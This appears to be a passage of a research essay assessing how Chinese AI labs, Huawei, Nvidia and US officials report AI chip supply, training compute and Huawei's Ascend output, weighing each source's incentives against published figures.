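MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, has disclosed both the cost of a single training run and its total research and development spending. It announced in June 2025 that it had trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning (practice with automatic scoring) on 512 H800s in three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at just over $2 an hour, similar to DeepSeek's rate. The prospectus for MiniMax's Hong Kong listing in January 2026 shows about $180 million of research and development spending in the first nine months of 2025. The M1 run accounts for 0.3% of that.

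Zhipu, a Beijing lab also called Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong the same week. According to its prospectus, it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, including about 1.55 billion yuan ($215 million) on computing services. At DeepSeek's assumed $2 an hour, that would rent about 12,000 H800s for the whole year, or nearly 40 times the GPU-hours of V3. The actual number of chips depends on which ones Zhipu rented and at what price. Spending figures are hard to fake because auditors check them, but they don't show which chips a company rented or where those chips were.

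Both companies warn in their prospectuses that American export controls could limit their access to chips. This is only weak evidence of a shortage, because shareholders can sue a company for omitting a risk but rarely for including an unnecessary one, so lawyers list nearly every risk. Zhipu had more to explain because BIS had put it on the US trade blacklist in January 2025. At the time, Zhipu said this would not substantially affect its business, which its investors would have wanted to hear.

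Executives of listed companies also answer analysts' questions after each set of results. In May 2025, a month after the US government stopped H20 sales, Martin Lau of Tencent said the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. In November 2025, Tencent said it would invest less that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips. By late 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Lau was admitting that training of Tencent's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late.

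These statements could all have been true when Lau and Tencent made them, because a stockpile that is ample in 2025 can be too small in 2026. Tencent's accounts support this explanation, since its capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 was about a quarter lower than a year earlier, while its American competitors were spending as much as they could. The earlier reassurance deserves more caution, because Tencent's investors were worried about chips that month and Lau had a strong reason to calm them.

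Hindustan Times reports that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. This statement is less against Alibaba's interest than it seems, because the company sells cloud computing. A shortage also means that customers want more than Alibaba can supply, and it gives the company an excuse if growth slows. The warning also makes T-Head, the Alibaba subsidiary whose chips will increasingly train the company's Qwen models, look more valuable.

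Small labs have more reason than Tencent or Alibaba to hide a shortage. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, nonetheless told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025). His remark is more credible than most press remarks because he made it before DeepSeek was famous, and a lab with plenty of smuggled chips would gain little by drawing attention to its chip supply. However, the remark would also have been useful to DeepSeek if it wanted Beijing's help.

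### Where the technical reports stop

Disclosure varies widely between labs, and even between models from the same lab. Moonshot wrote in July 2025 that it had trained its Kimi K2 model on H800s, but not how many. It named the H800 again for K2.5 in early 2026. When the press put the cost of another version, K2 Thinking, at $4.6 million, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this was not an official number and that training costs were hard to state because so much of the work was research and experiments. Few labs have been as direct about the difference between the cost of a training run and the cost of the whole research programme.

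In March 2025, researchers at Ant Group, the finance company behind the payment service Alipay, described training their Ling models on five types of chip, which they labelled A to E. They gave each type's speed and memory, and reported that using the cheaper ones cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens from 6.35 million to 5.08 million yuan. Type D, with 80 gigabytes of memory and a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, matches both the H800 and the H100. Those chips differ in the speed of their links, which the researchers did not list, so a reader cannot tell whether Ant's type D chips were legal.

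The delivery company Meituan wrote in September 2025 that it had trained its LongCat-Flash model on tens of thousands of "accelerators", a word for AI chips of any make. Training on more than 20 trillion tokens took 30 days. LongCat-Flash uses about 27 billion parameters per token on average, so training needed about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly the same as DeepSeek's V3. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, fewer than 4,000 chips would have finished in 30 days. If Meituan really used 20,000 or more chips for the whole run, the chips were probably much weaker than H800s, or the software used them inefficiently.

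| Model | Date | Chip | Number | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | H800 | 2,048 | 2.788 million GPU-hours |
| Ant Ling | March 2025 | Five types, unnamed | Not stated | 5.08–6.35 million yuan per trillion tokens |
| MiniMax M1 (reinforcement learning only) | June 2025 | H800 | 512 | Three weeks, $534,700 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | July 2025 | H800 | Not stated | Not stated |
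| Meituan LongCat-Flash | September 2025 | Unnamed | Tens of thousands | 30 days |
| DeepSeek V4 (main training) | April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The most striking change is DeepSeek's. The infrastructure and pre-training sections of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) do not give the training chip, the number of chips, the GPU-hours or the cost, although DeepSeek published the model's number of layers, its learning rates and the fixes used when training became unstable.

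Readers can still estimate the training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which required about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. At V3's training speed, this would take nearly 8 million H800-hours, or about 160 days on V3's cluster. DeepSeek therefore either spent more than five months on the run or used a larger or newer cluster than the one it described in 2024.

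### Claims of training on Chinese chips

RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, reports that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware by June 2025. In May 2025, Huawei researchers reported training one of the largest, the 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of peak speed. Huawei benefits from this claim, but it gave enough detail for engineers to check whether the numbers are consistent. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, a much smaller image-generation model, entirely on Ascend chips. Because Zhipu is on the US blacklist, Ascend is the safest hardware for it to name.

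The evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips is much thinner, although the claim spread further. On the day of the model's release, Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips for training. Shares in SMIC, which makes the chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong. But Gizchina reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed its training chips. Quartz (2026) reported that nobody knew how the training work was split between Huawei and Nvidia chips, though Huawei said its processors had played a role.

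In the infrastructure section of its V4 report, DeepSeek wrote that it had "validated" a technique for letting chips calculate while they exchange data on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. A lab can validate such a technique on a few machines. DeepSeek reported speed gains for running the model and for generating practice answers during reinforcement learning, but not for the main training. The code it released for the technique uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

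Huawei's announcement was also easy to misread. According to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*, Huawei's full range of large Ascend systems supports V4, and Huawei had adapted one of them, the A3, for training. This describes what customers can do with the finished model. *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) described post-training V4 models (tuning them after the main training) on a Huawei system. So Ascend chips can do some training of V4, but DeepSeek had already completed the main training by then.

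DeepSeek may still have done part of the original work on Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates a report by the Chinese news site 36Kr that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia to Ascend. 36Kr also reported that the lab had a serious training failure in mid-2025. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend, failed, and gone back to Nvidia for training. It is not clear from either account which chips DeepSeek finally used to train V4.

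Beijing likes such claims because they suggest that its policy is working. Xi Jinping called for "self-reliance" in AI hardware and software at a Politburo meeting in April 2025, according to RAND. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (Cheng, 2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, presented V4 as a milestone. DeepSeek had helped by working with Huawei and Cambricon, both Chinese chipmakers, before the release while giving Nvidia and AMD no early access, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026). A lab that pleases Beijing this way might later find it easier to get permission to import chips.

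The claim that Ascend chips trained V4 also helps DeepSeek in the United States, because readers who believe it have no reason to ask whether DeepSeek had restricted Nvidia chips. A lab that used both would want people to talk about the Ascend chips. This motive doesn't show that DeepSeek had restricted chips. DeepSeek also didn't need to say anything false, since a headline writer could have changed "runs on" to "trained on".

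### Official totals for "intelligent computing power"

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing power", the combined peak speed of the AI chips in Chinese data centres. In June 2025 it was 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, and an H100 reaches 989 trillion at that precision, so:

788 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 800,000 H100s

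Nvidia advertises a doubled peak for calculations that can skip zeros. If some data centres reported that figure, the true equivalent would be lower, possibly by as much as half. The total also leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Official figures can also be misleading when compared with each other. Officials put China's intelligent computing power at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024 and at 748 exaflops in March 2025. Capacity can't have grown eightfold in three months, and the earlier figure was probably at 32-bit precision, at which AI chips are many times slower.

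Local governments have reasons to overstate their computing capacity. A 2023 national plan set targets for computing power, and officials who meet targets tend to get promoted. Data centre developers want subsidies and cheap land and electricity, so they may count equipment they have only ordered. Since Beijing told state-funded data centres to get rid of foreign chips, some operators have also had a reason to be vague about what they own. Outsiders cannot check the national total because it is not broken down by chip.

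Even capacity that exists may be little used, yet the official total counts it in full. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. That July, Reuters reported that data centres were using only 20–30% of their capacity, and that Beijing planned a national network to sell the surplus. Many developers had built in remote provinces with cheap power, too far from their customers, or had bought chips that didn't suit customers' needs. RAND also describes the way China allocates AI chips to companies as wasteful. Alibaba can therefore be short of compute while other data centres in China sit idle, because their scattered chips are little use for training a large model.

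### Falsehood, silence and commercial secrecy

Nobody has publicly shown that a hardware figure in these papers, technical reports or prospectuses is false, but nobody has audited the labs' chips either, so this is weak evidence that the figures are accurate. Omissions are much easier to show. None of the labs has published a full list of its chips, and none of the technical reports accounts for the failed runs and experiments behind a model.

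American labs also withhold details about their compute. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the hardware or the amount of training compute, citing competition and safety. CTV News notes that OpenAI has not given detailed costs for any of its releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said only that training its foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. A lab may also have promised a cloud provider not to discuss their contract.

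When a lab stops disclosing its compute, that is more informative than constant silence like OpenAI's. DeepSeek described its cluster and costs in 2024 and again in 2025, then left them out of its main account of V4's training. The use of restricted chips would explain the omission, as would a mix of Huawei and Nvidia hardware that might annoy Beijing. But V4 was also a much larger training run than V3, and DeepSeek may have had no low cost to advertise this time.

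## Competing figures for Huawei's chip output

How far Chinese labs can switch to Ascend chips depends on how many Huawei can supply. Huawei does not publish its output, and outside figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to 1 million chips.

The lowest figure comes from the US Commerce Department. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" and that most or all of those chips would go to companies in China. Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that he was answering a question from the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently used the same number, and Huizenga asked whether it was an official projection and whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's. According to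 TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), Lutnick was talking about advanced chips of the kind used in AI training or smartphones. But the number can't have included phone chips, because Huawei alone ships tens of millions of phones a year.

Other figures are several times as high. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 910B and 910C chips that year, to customers including state-owned telecom carriers and ByteDance, according to TrendForce. In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated shipments of 805,000. The Wire China has reviewed a report to the US government in which Nvidia put Huawei's 2025 sales at 1 million.

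A lower estimate, about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, is implied by what people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg. They said Huawei would make about 600,000 in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

| Speaker | Date | What the figure counts | Figure for 2025 | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips | 200,000 or fewer | A low figure suggests that its export controls work |
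| Wall Street Journal's sources | April 2025 | 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei expected to deliver | Over 800,000 | Unknown |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Ascend chips shipped, including a forecast for the rest of the year | 805,000 | Sell research; want tighter controls, above all on memory |
| Bloomberg's sources | Autumn 2025 | 910Cs produced | About 300,000 | Unknown, but close to Huawei |
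| Nvidia | 2025 | Huawei AI chips sold | 1 million | Wants permission to sell to China |

### Capacity, dies and deliveries

An Ascend chip contains one or more dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic. The older 910B has one and the 910C has two. Each chip also needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the dies busy.

American rules bar the Taiwanese foundry TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, which should have left Huawei dependent on the Chinese foundry SMIC. But Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through Sophgo, another Chinese company. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, these were enough to make 800,000 of Huawei's 910B chips and 1.05 million of its 910Cs.

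Of the 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues estimated for 2025, 653,000 were 910Cs. If the other 152,000 were 910Bs, the year's shipments contained:

653,000 × 2 + 152,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies

The same analysts estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which would have required at least another half a million dies. If one package in five failed in assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million dies across 2024 and 2025. It could therefore have made every Ascend chip for those two years with TSMC's dies, without any from SMIC.

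Some physical evidence suggests that foreign companies supplied many of the parts in Huawei's chips. Moolenaar's December 2025 letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP cites the firm TechInsights, which took apart Huawei's 910C and found TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. But a teardown of a few chips can't show what share of all the dies SMIC made.

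Kessler could have been right about how many chips Chinese factories could make even if Huawei delivered four times as many, because Huawei was drawing on stock. This reading accounts for about 605,000 of the 800,000-chip difference between the lowest and highest figures in the table.

Kessler may not have meant this. He spoke of where the chips would be delivered, which suggests he meant finished chips from any source, and his audience had little reason to think of stockpiled dies. In a July 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar cited the 200,000 figure to argue that Chinese chips were unlikely to replace Nvidia's H20s if Washington blocked H20 sales. That argument depends on how many chips Huawei could deliver, which was probably much higher than 200,000.

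Patel and colleagues reject 200,000 even as a measure of Chinese production, because SMIC can choose how much of its capacity to give to Ascend. A rough calculation supports them. TrendForce cites a CSIS estimate that SMIC could process 20,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month on its 7-nanometre production line, with about 20% of the resulting dies working. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so about 16 would work. Each 910C needs two dies, so 200,000 of them would take 25,000 wafers a year, about a tenth of that capacity. SMIC used much of the rest for phone chips, which were more profitable. "Capacity" could therefore mean 200,000 chips or several times that, depending on how many phone chips Huawei was willing to give up.

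Patel and colleagues thought that memory limited Huawei's output more than dies did, and that Huawei could have made well over 805,000 chips if it had had more memory.

The mix of chips could account for the remaining 195,000, the gap between Patel and colleagues and Nvidia. A million chips of which 46% were 910Cs would contain the same 1.46 million dies as their 805,000. No published breakdown of Nvidia's million exists to confirm this, but Nvidia didn't inflate every number. It put Huawei's 2024 sales at 200,000 to 450,000, below the 507,000 of Patel and colleagues. (A low starting point does make growth look faster. Nvidia's figures imply that Huawei's sales at least doubled in 2025, while those of Patel and colleagues imply growth of 59%.)

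If all the speakers' statements are read as charitably as possible, the figures can be explained without bias. Under the least charitable reading, Commerce's figure was too low by a factor of four and Nvidia's was too high by about a quarter.

Both readings assume that about 800,000 is right, but there are reasons to doubt that figure. Bloomberg's sources implied fewer than half as many 910Cs as Patel and colleagues did. Huawei's revenue also looks low for 800,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives $7.5 billion for 2025, or $9,300 a chip for 805,000 chips and $37,500 a chip for 200,000. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for one of Huawei's newer chips, the 950DT. At that price, $7.5 billion would buy 375,000 chips. Older chips probably sold for less, and Huawei may have kept some for its own cloud business or booked some sales late, so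 the true number could still be 800,000. But the revenue fits a number between 400,000 and 800,000 better than it fits a million.

The figures near 800,000 are also not fully independent. Epoch AI also estimates 800,000 for 2025, but it takes important inputs on memory from SemiAnalysis, and Nvidia's report cites SemiAnalysis too. The Wall Street Journal's figure came earlier, but its sources were describing a plan.

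### Nvidia's case to Washington

Nvidia had much to gain from its report, because it was asking the Trump administration to let it sell advanced chips in China. Jensen Huang has put the Chinese market at $50 billion, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

Nvidia warned that Huawei's stock of chips and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". It did not say when this might happen and, according to The Wire China, did not mention that Huawei's chips perform worse than Nvidia's. Nvidia expected SMIC to have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, with output reaching 50,000 a month, and to be producing several million 910Bs by 2027.

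Nvidia took its estimates of Huawei's output from outsiders, including CSIS, SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, and did no new modelling. This makes it harder to accuse Nvidia of inventing numbers, especially as SemiAnalysis favours tighter export controls. But Nvidia could still choose which estimates to pass on. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published a high estimate of SMIC's capacity alongside a forecast that the memory shortage would limit Huawei to 300,000 chips or fewer in 2026. It is unclear whether Nvidia told officials about that forecast.

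Nvidia also cited a Reuters report that Huawei had a stockpile of 2 to 3 million AI chips from TSMC. These were dies, enough for about 1.85 million finished chips if Huawei could get the memory. People often confuse dies with finished chips, as in the Tom's Hardware headline *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

The claim about global demand is inconsistent with Nvidia's own numbers. A million Huawei chips in 2025 compares with about 4.5 million from Nvidia, most of which are several times as powerful. In the first quarter of 2026, Huawei accounted for 6% of AI chips sold worldwide, or about 3% after adjusting for performance, according to Epoch AI figures quoted by The Wire China.

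Three specialists criticised the report in The Wire China. Gregory Allen, an expert on chip controls who supports them, accused Nvidia of trying to scare policymakers and objected that a count of chips is little guide to whether they can compete. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official who helped design the controls, said that Huawei's chips were far worse and that it couldn't make nearly enough of them. Allen and McGuire have their own stake in the controls, but anyone can check their argument against Nvidia's published specifications without having to trust either man much.

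Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make so many chips itself. Huawei's reliance on TSMC is good evidence that domestic capacity was limited in 2023 and 2024, when TSMC made the dies, but weaker evidence about 2026, because SMIC has expanded since. Heim also compared the stockpile with the more than 60 million 910C-equivalents that he expects the United States to produce in 2025 and 2026 combined. He thinks there are good arguments against export controls, but that Nvidia was using technical terms to confuse people.

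An Nvidia spokesperson declined to discuss the report but defended the general point, saying that China's ability to make competitive AI systems in quantity "is a fact" and citing leading Chinese models optimised for domestic hardware as evidence. The spokesperson added that Nvidia puts national security ahead of commercial opportunity. Such models show that Ascend chips are useful, but they don't establish how many Huawei can make, since engineers can adapt a model to a chip that is in short supply.

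Huang has used an even broader measure. In the podcast interview where he argued that China already had enough compute for frontier AI, he said China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips, "maybe more". ChinaTalk suspects this figure comes from a 2024 projection by Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, about new factories for older types of chip, the kind that control car engines and washing machines. ChinaTalk puts the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia B200 at about 20,000 times that of a typical car chip, but it seems to have used twice the B200's real 8-bit speed. Even at a ratio of 9,000, China would need 900 million car chips to match the arithmetic speed of 100,000 B200s, and no one could link them together to train a model.

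Huang also asked why China couldn't just put four or ten times as many AI chips together, given its cheap energy. That is a better argument, and Huawei builds very large systems for this reason. But Huawei still has to make the extra chips, and cheap energy doesn't relieve a shortage of memory or good dies.

### Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's output by multiplying the number of chips each made by their performance. He estimated that if Huawei made 800,000 910Cs in 2025, they would supply about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's chips from that year. If it made 400,000, which he considered more likely, they would supply under 3%.

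He wants the controls to stay. He sees Huawei's weakness as proof that they work, and he called the decision to sell H200s a massive risk. He calculated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

His 5% is easy to check roughly. He gives the 910C 80% of the H200's rated performance, which makes it worth 0.8 H100e. Huang had said that Nvidia would make 4 to 5 million chips in 2025, and McGuire took 4.5 million, of which press reports suggested 80% would be Blackwells and the rest Hoppers. Counting each Blackwell as a B200, at 2.3 H100e, gives:

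Huawei: 800,000 × 0.8 = 640,000 H100e

Nvidia: 3.6 million × 2.3 + 0.9 million × 1 ≈ 9.2 million H100e

The ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's is 7%. McGuire's exact figure, 5.3%, implies about 12 million H100e for Nvidia. He probably counted many of the Blackwells as B300s, whose TPP seems to overstate their 8-bit speed. Using TPP favours Nvidia slightly, but Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's either way.

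Some of his other assumptions favour Huawei. He treats all 800,000 chips as 910Cs, although about a fifth were probably the weaker 910B. He also uses advertised speeds, while noting that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100 in practice. By McGuire's estimates, Google's chips would add 34% to Nvidia's computing power, and chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon would add 12% to Huawei's. Including both would lower his ratio from 5.3% to 4.4%.

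McGuire overstates how generous his figure of 800,000 is. He describes it as double the highest public estimates, but the Wall Street Journal's sources and Patel and colleagues had both given slightly higher ones. He credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. Patel and colleagues gave a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, for what Chinese memory could support in 2026, so he may have attached their forecast to the wrong year. The mistake helps his case by making an ordinary estimate look extreme, but it barely affects the result because he used 800,000 in the calculation anyway.

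More importantly, the 5% figure compares one year of Huawei's production with one year of Nvidia's worldwide production, so it leaves out the chips that China had already imported, smuggled or rented. Huawei's output can also matter a great deal in China even if it is small beside Nvidia's. With the chip mix that Patel and colleagues give, Huawei's 2025 shipments come to about 580,000 H100e, more than the 460,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates for all of China's legal imports up to April 2025. McGuire's calculation counters Nvidia's warning about the global market, but it is a much weaker response to the concern that Nvidia will lose Chinese customers.

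Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equal to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), while Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e. Huawei's share would be just under 4%, and Epoch AI doubts it could exceed 6%. Huawei would make nearly twice as many chips as in 2025, but their total computing power would grow by only about 50%. The new Ascend 950 has smaller dies than the 910C and about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because it now has to rely on SMIC, and small dies are less likely to contain a defect.

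Half of the 1.5 million are 950PRs, which Epoch AI believes use a slower type of memory that China can make in quantity. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models, and expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. If Epoch AI is right, Patel and colleagues underestimated how far Huawei could work around the HBM shortage. Their forecast supported their call for stricter memory controls, but a sincere analyst could easily have made the same error in September 2025.

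In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity that year as the United States. This is lower than Epoch AI's 4% partly because the United States has chip designers besides Nvidia.

### Did the official estimate follow the policy?

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. US officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, a person familiar with the deliberations told Bloomberg (*Trump's Reprieve for Nvidia's H200 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains*, 2025). Six months earlier Kessler had given a figure of 200,000 for 2025.

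"A few million" is at least ten times 200,000. The two figures are for different years, and Huawei's output was growing, but Epoch AI's estimates for those years differ by a factor of less than two. Epoch AI's 1.5 million for 2026 also includes only 430,000 910Cs. Even Nvidia, which had a strong incentive to give a high figure, expected SMIC's output of 910Cs to reach only 50,000 a month, or 600,000 a year. That figure matches the plan Bloomberg's sources described in the autumn, and Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* gives it alongside the officials' much higher number.

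The new evidence since June was mixed. Patel and colleagues argued in September that Commerce's estimate was far too low. They thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, but that its likely memory supply would limit it to 300,000 at most. The TechInsights teardown later suggested that Huawei still depended on foreign parts. An official could reach "a few million" by counting the dies SMIC might make and ignoring the memory limit. If that is what happened, the administration used a narrow definition of capacity in June and a very loose one in December.

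Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of linked 910Cs, also impressed officials, who judged it as good as Nvidia's NVL72. SemiAnalysis had already described the system in April, two months before Kessler testified. CloudMatrix needs 384 chips to compete with Nvidia's 72, so its performance is a poor guide to total computing power in a country short of chips.

Moolenaar disputed the December estimate and asked Lutnick to provide the evidence by 15 January 2026. That July, Kessler (2026) gave no new figure for Huawei in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

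The official figure from June looks too low and the one from December too high, and each suited the policy of its time. The June figure made the export controls look effective, as in the headline of Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), while the December figure made H200 sales look harmless. This is what one would expect if officials choose estimates to support decisions, but some of the evidence doesn't fit. Kessler told Congress in June not to take too much comfort from his number because China was catching up quickly, and the administration agreed to license H20s that summer without first announcing a higher estimate. The December figure also rests on one anonymous person, who may have wanted the decision to look better reasoned than it was.

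### Huawei's own claims

On 10 June 2025, two days before Kessler testified, Chinese state media quoted Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, as saying that the United States was exaggerating Huawei's achievements in AI chips. A chipmaker doesn't usually tell customers that its products are overrated, so this counts as a statement against commercial interest. But US officials were also an audience, and Ren may have had reason to play down Huawei's progress to them. He gave no production figure, so his remark supports neither 200,000 nor 800,000.

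Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, was bolder in 2026. According to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, he said that by Huawei's own estimate Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though he gave no sales figures. This is probably true and tells outsiders little about Huawei's output. Huang had himself said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, and Nvidia's latest outlook assumed no data-centre sales there. Huawei could have outsold Nvidia with 200,000 chips or with 1.5 million. (Both men were talking about official sales, which exclude smuggled chips.)

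Huang had his own reason to cite the zero figure, which supported his argument that American export policy had backfired. The two rivals therefore agree about who is winning in China, though for different reasons.

Xu also conceded that a single Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, and said that Huawei had no plans for large-scale exports because it couldn't meet demand at home. Huawei has reasons to report a shortage, since it makes the chips look popular and Beijing would want Chinese customers to come first. Still, Xu's account of the shortage agrees with the independent estimates and contradicts Nvidia's warning that Huawei could supply the world.

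## Competing claims about restricted Nvidia chips in China

Nvidia told Washington that Huawei made a large number of chips, but Nvidia benefits if Washington believes that few restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Supporters of tighter controls have the opposite interest. Both sides made confident claims in 2025, when little evidence was public.

### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

Wang told CNBC in January 2025, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." His wording suggests that he got the number from someone else, but he didn't name the source. His company, Scale AI, sold training data to American AI labs and worked for the US Defense Department. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) reports that Wang had framed the AI race as a war that the United States must win. He also said that DeepSeek's R1 had matched or beaten the best American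 models in Scale AI's own tests. For his customers, secret H100s were a more comfortable explanation of that result than better engineering.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. He gave no evidence, so his reply was not a second source for the claim.

The number probably began as a count of all Hopper chips. In November 2024 Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, wrote on X that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips, which would include H800s and H20s. The technology analyst Ben Thompson guessed in January 2025 that Wang was repeating Patel's figure, and *DeepSeek*, from the German technology site heise, also suggests that Wang misunderstood a Hopper total.

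Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, tried to correct the claim on 31 January. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, which they said was "not the same as 50,000 H100". They thought about 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, with orders for many more H20s. Heise puts the H20s at 30,000 and adds 10,000 older A100s, which DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought in 2021.

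| Chip | Number | In H100e | Open sale in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Until April 2025 |
| All Hopper | 50,000 | 24,500 | |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Until October 2022 |
| All | 60,000 | 27,700 | |

Replacing "Hopper" with "H100" therefore doubled DeepSeek's apparent computing power from these chips and multiplied its apparent number of restricted chips by five. On this breakdown, DeepSeek could have bought 40,000 of the 50,000 Hoppers legally.

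The lawful part is easy to believe, since 10,000 H800s would be about 9% of the H800s that ChinaTalk thinks Nvidia sold in China, and 30,000 H20s would be 2% of the H20s. There are no lawful sales to compare with the H100 figure. Some of the H100s may also have been outside China, since Patel and colleagues wrote of "access" and said that the chips were spread over several places. If DeepSeek rented some H100s abroad, it may not have broken any rules. High-Flyer also used the chips for trading, so DeepSeek could not have devoted all of them to its models.

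Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had at least as much reason as Wang to repeat the more alarming version, but he reported the claim accurately. In an essay that January, he cited a reported 50,000 Hopper chips, said he couldn't be certain of the report, and explained which types had been legal and when. He went too far in concluding that any H100s must have been smuggled, because they could have been rented.

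The House Select Committee on the CCP was less careful in its April 2025 report on DeepSeek, where it wrote that the company reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were restricted at the time of the report. The H800 and the H20 both needed licences by then, so the claim could be true even if DeepSeek had bought most of its chips while they were on open sale.

Journalists also overstated DeepSeek's own claim. McKenna wrote that DeepSeek said it had access only to H800s and A100s, but the V3 report covers only the chips used for one training run.

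No published invoice or serial number confirms the 10,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, but heise explains that they calculated this from the number of chips, so it isn't separate evidence. They also mention job adverts in which DeepSeek promised staff unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips. The roughly 12,000 chips DeepSeek has acknowledged would nearly be enough to make the adverts true.

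SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest, because it sells subscribers a detailed model of who owns which chips and its article advertises that model. But it also favours tighter controls, and its correction removed four-fifths of the restricted chips from a claim that supported that position. Its breakdown deserves more trust than Wang's figure, though the H100s it includes remain unproven.

### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

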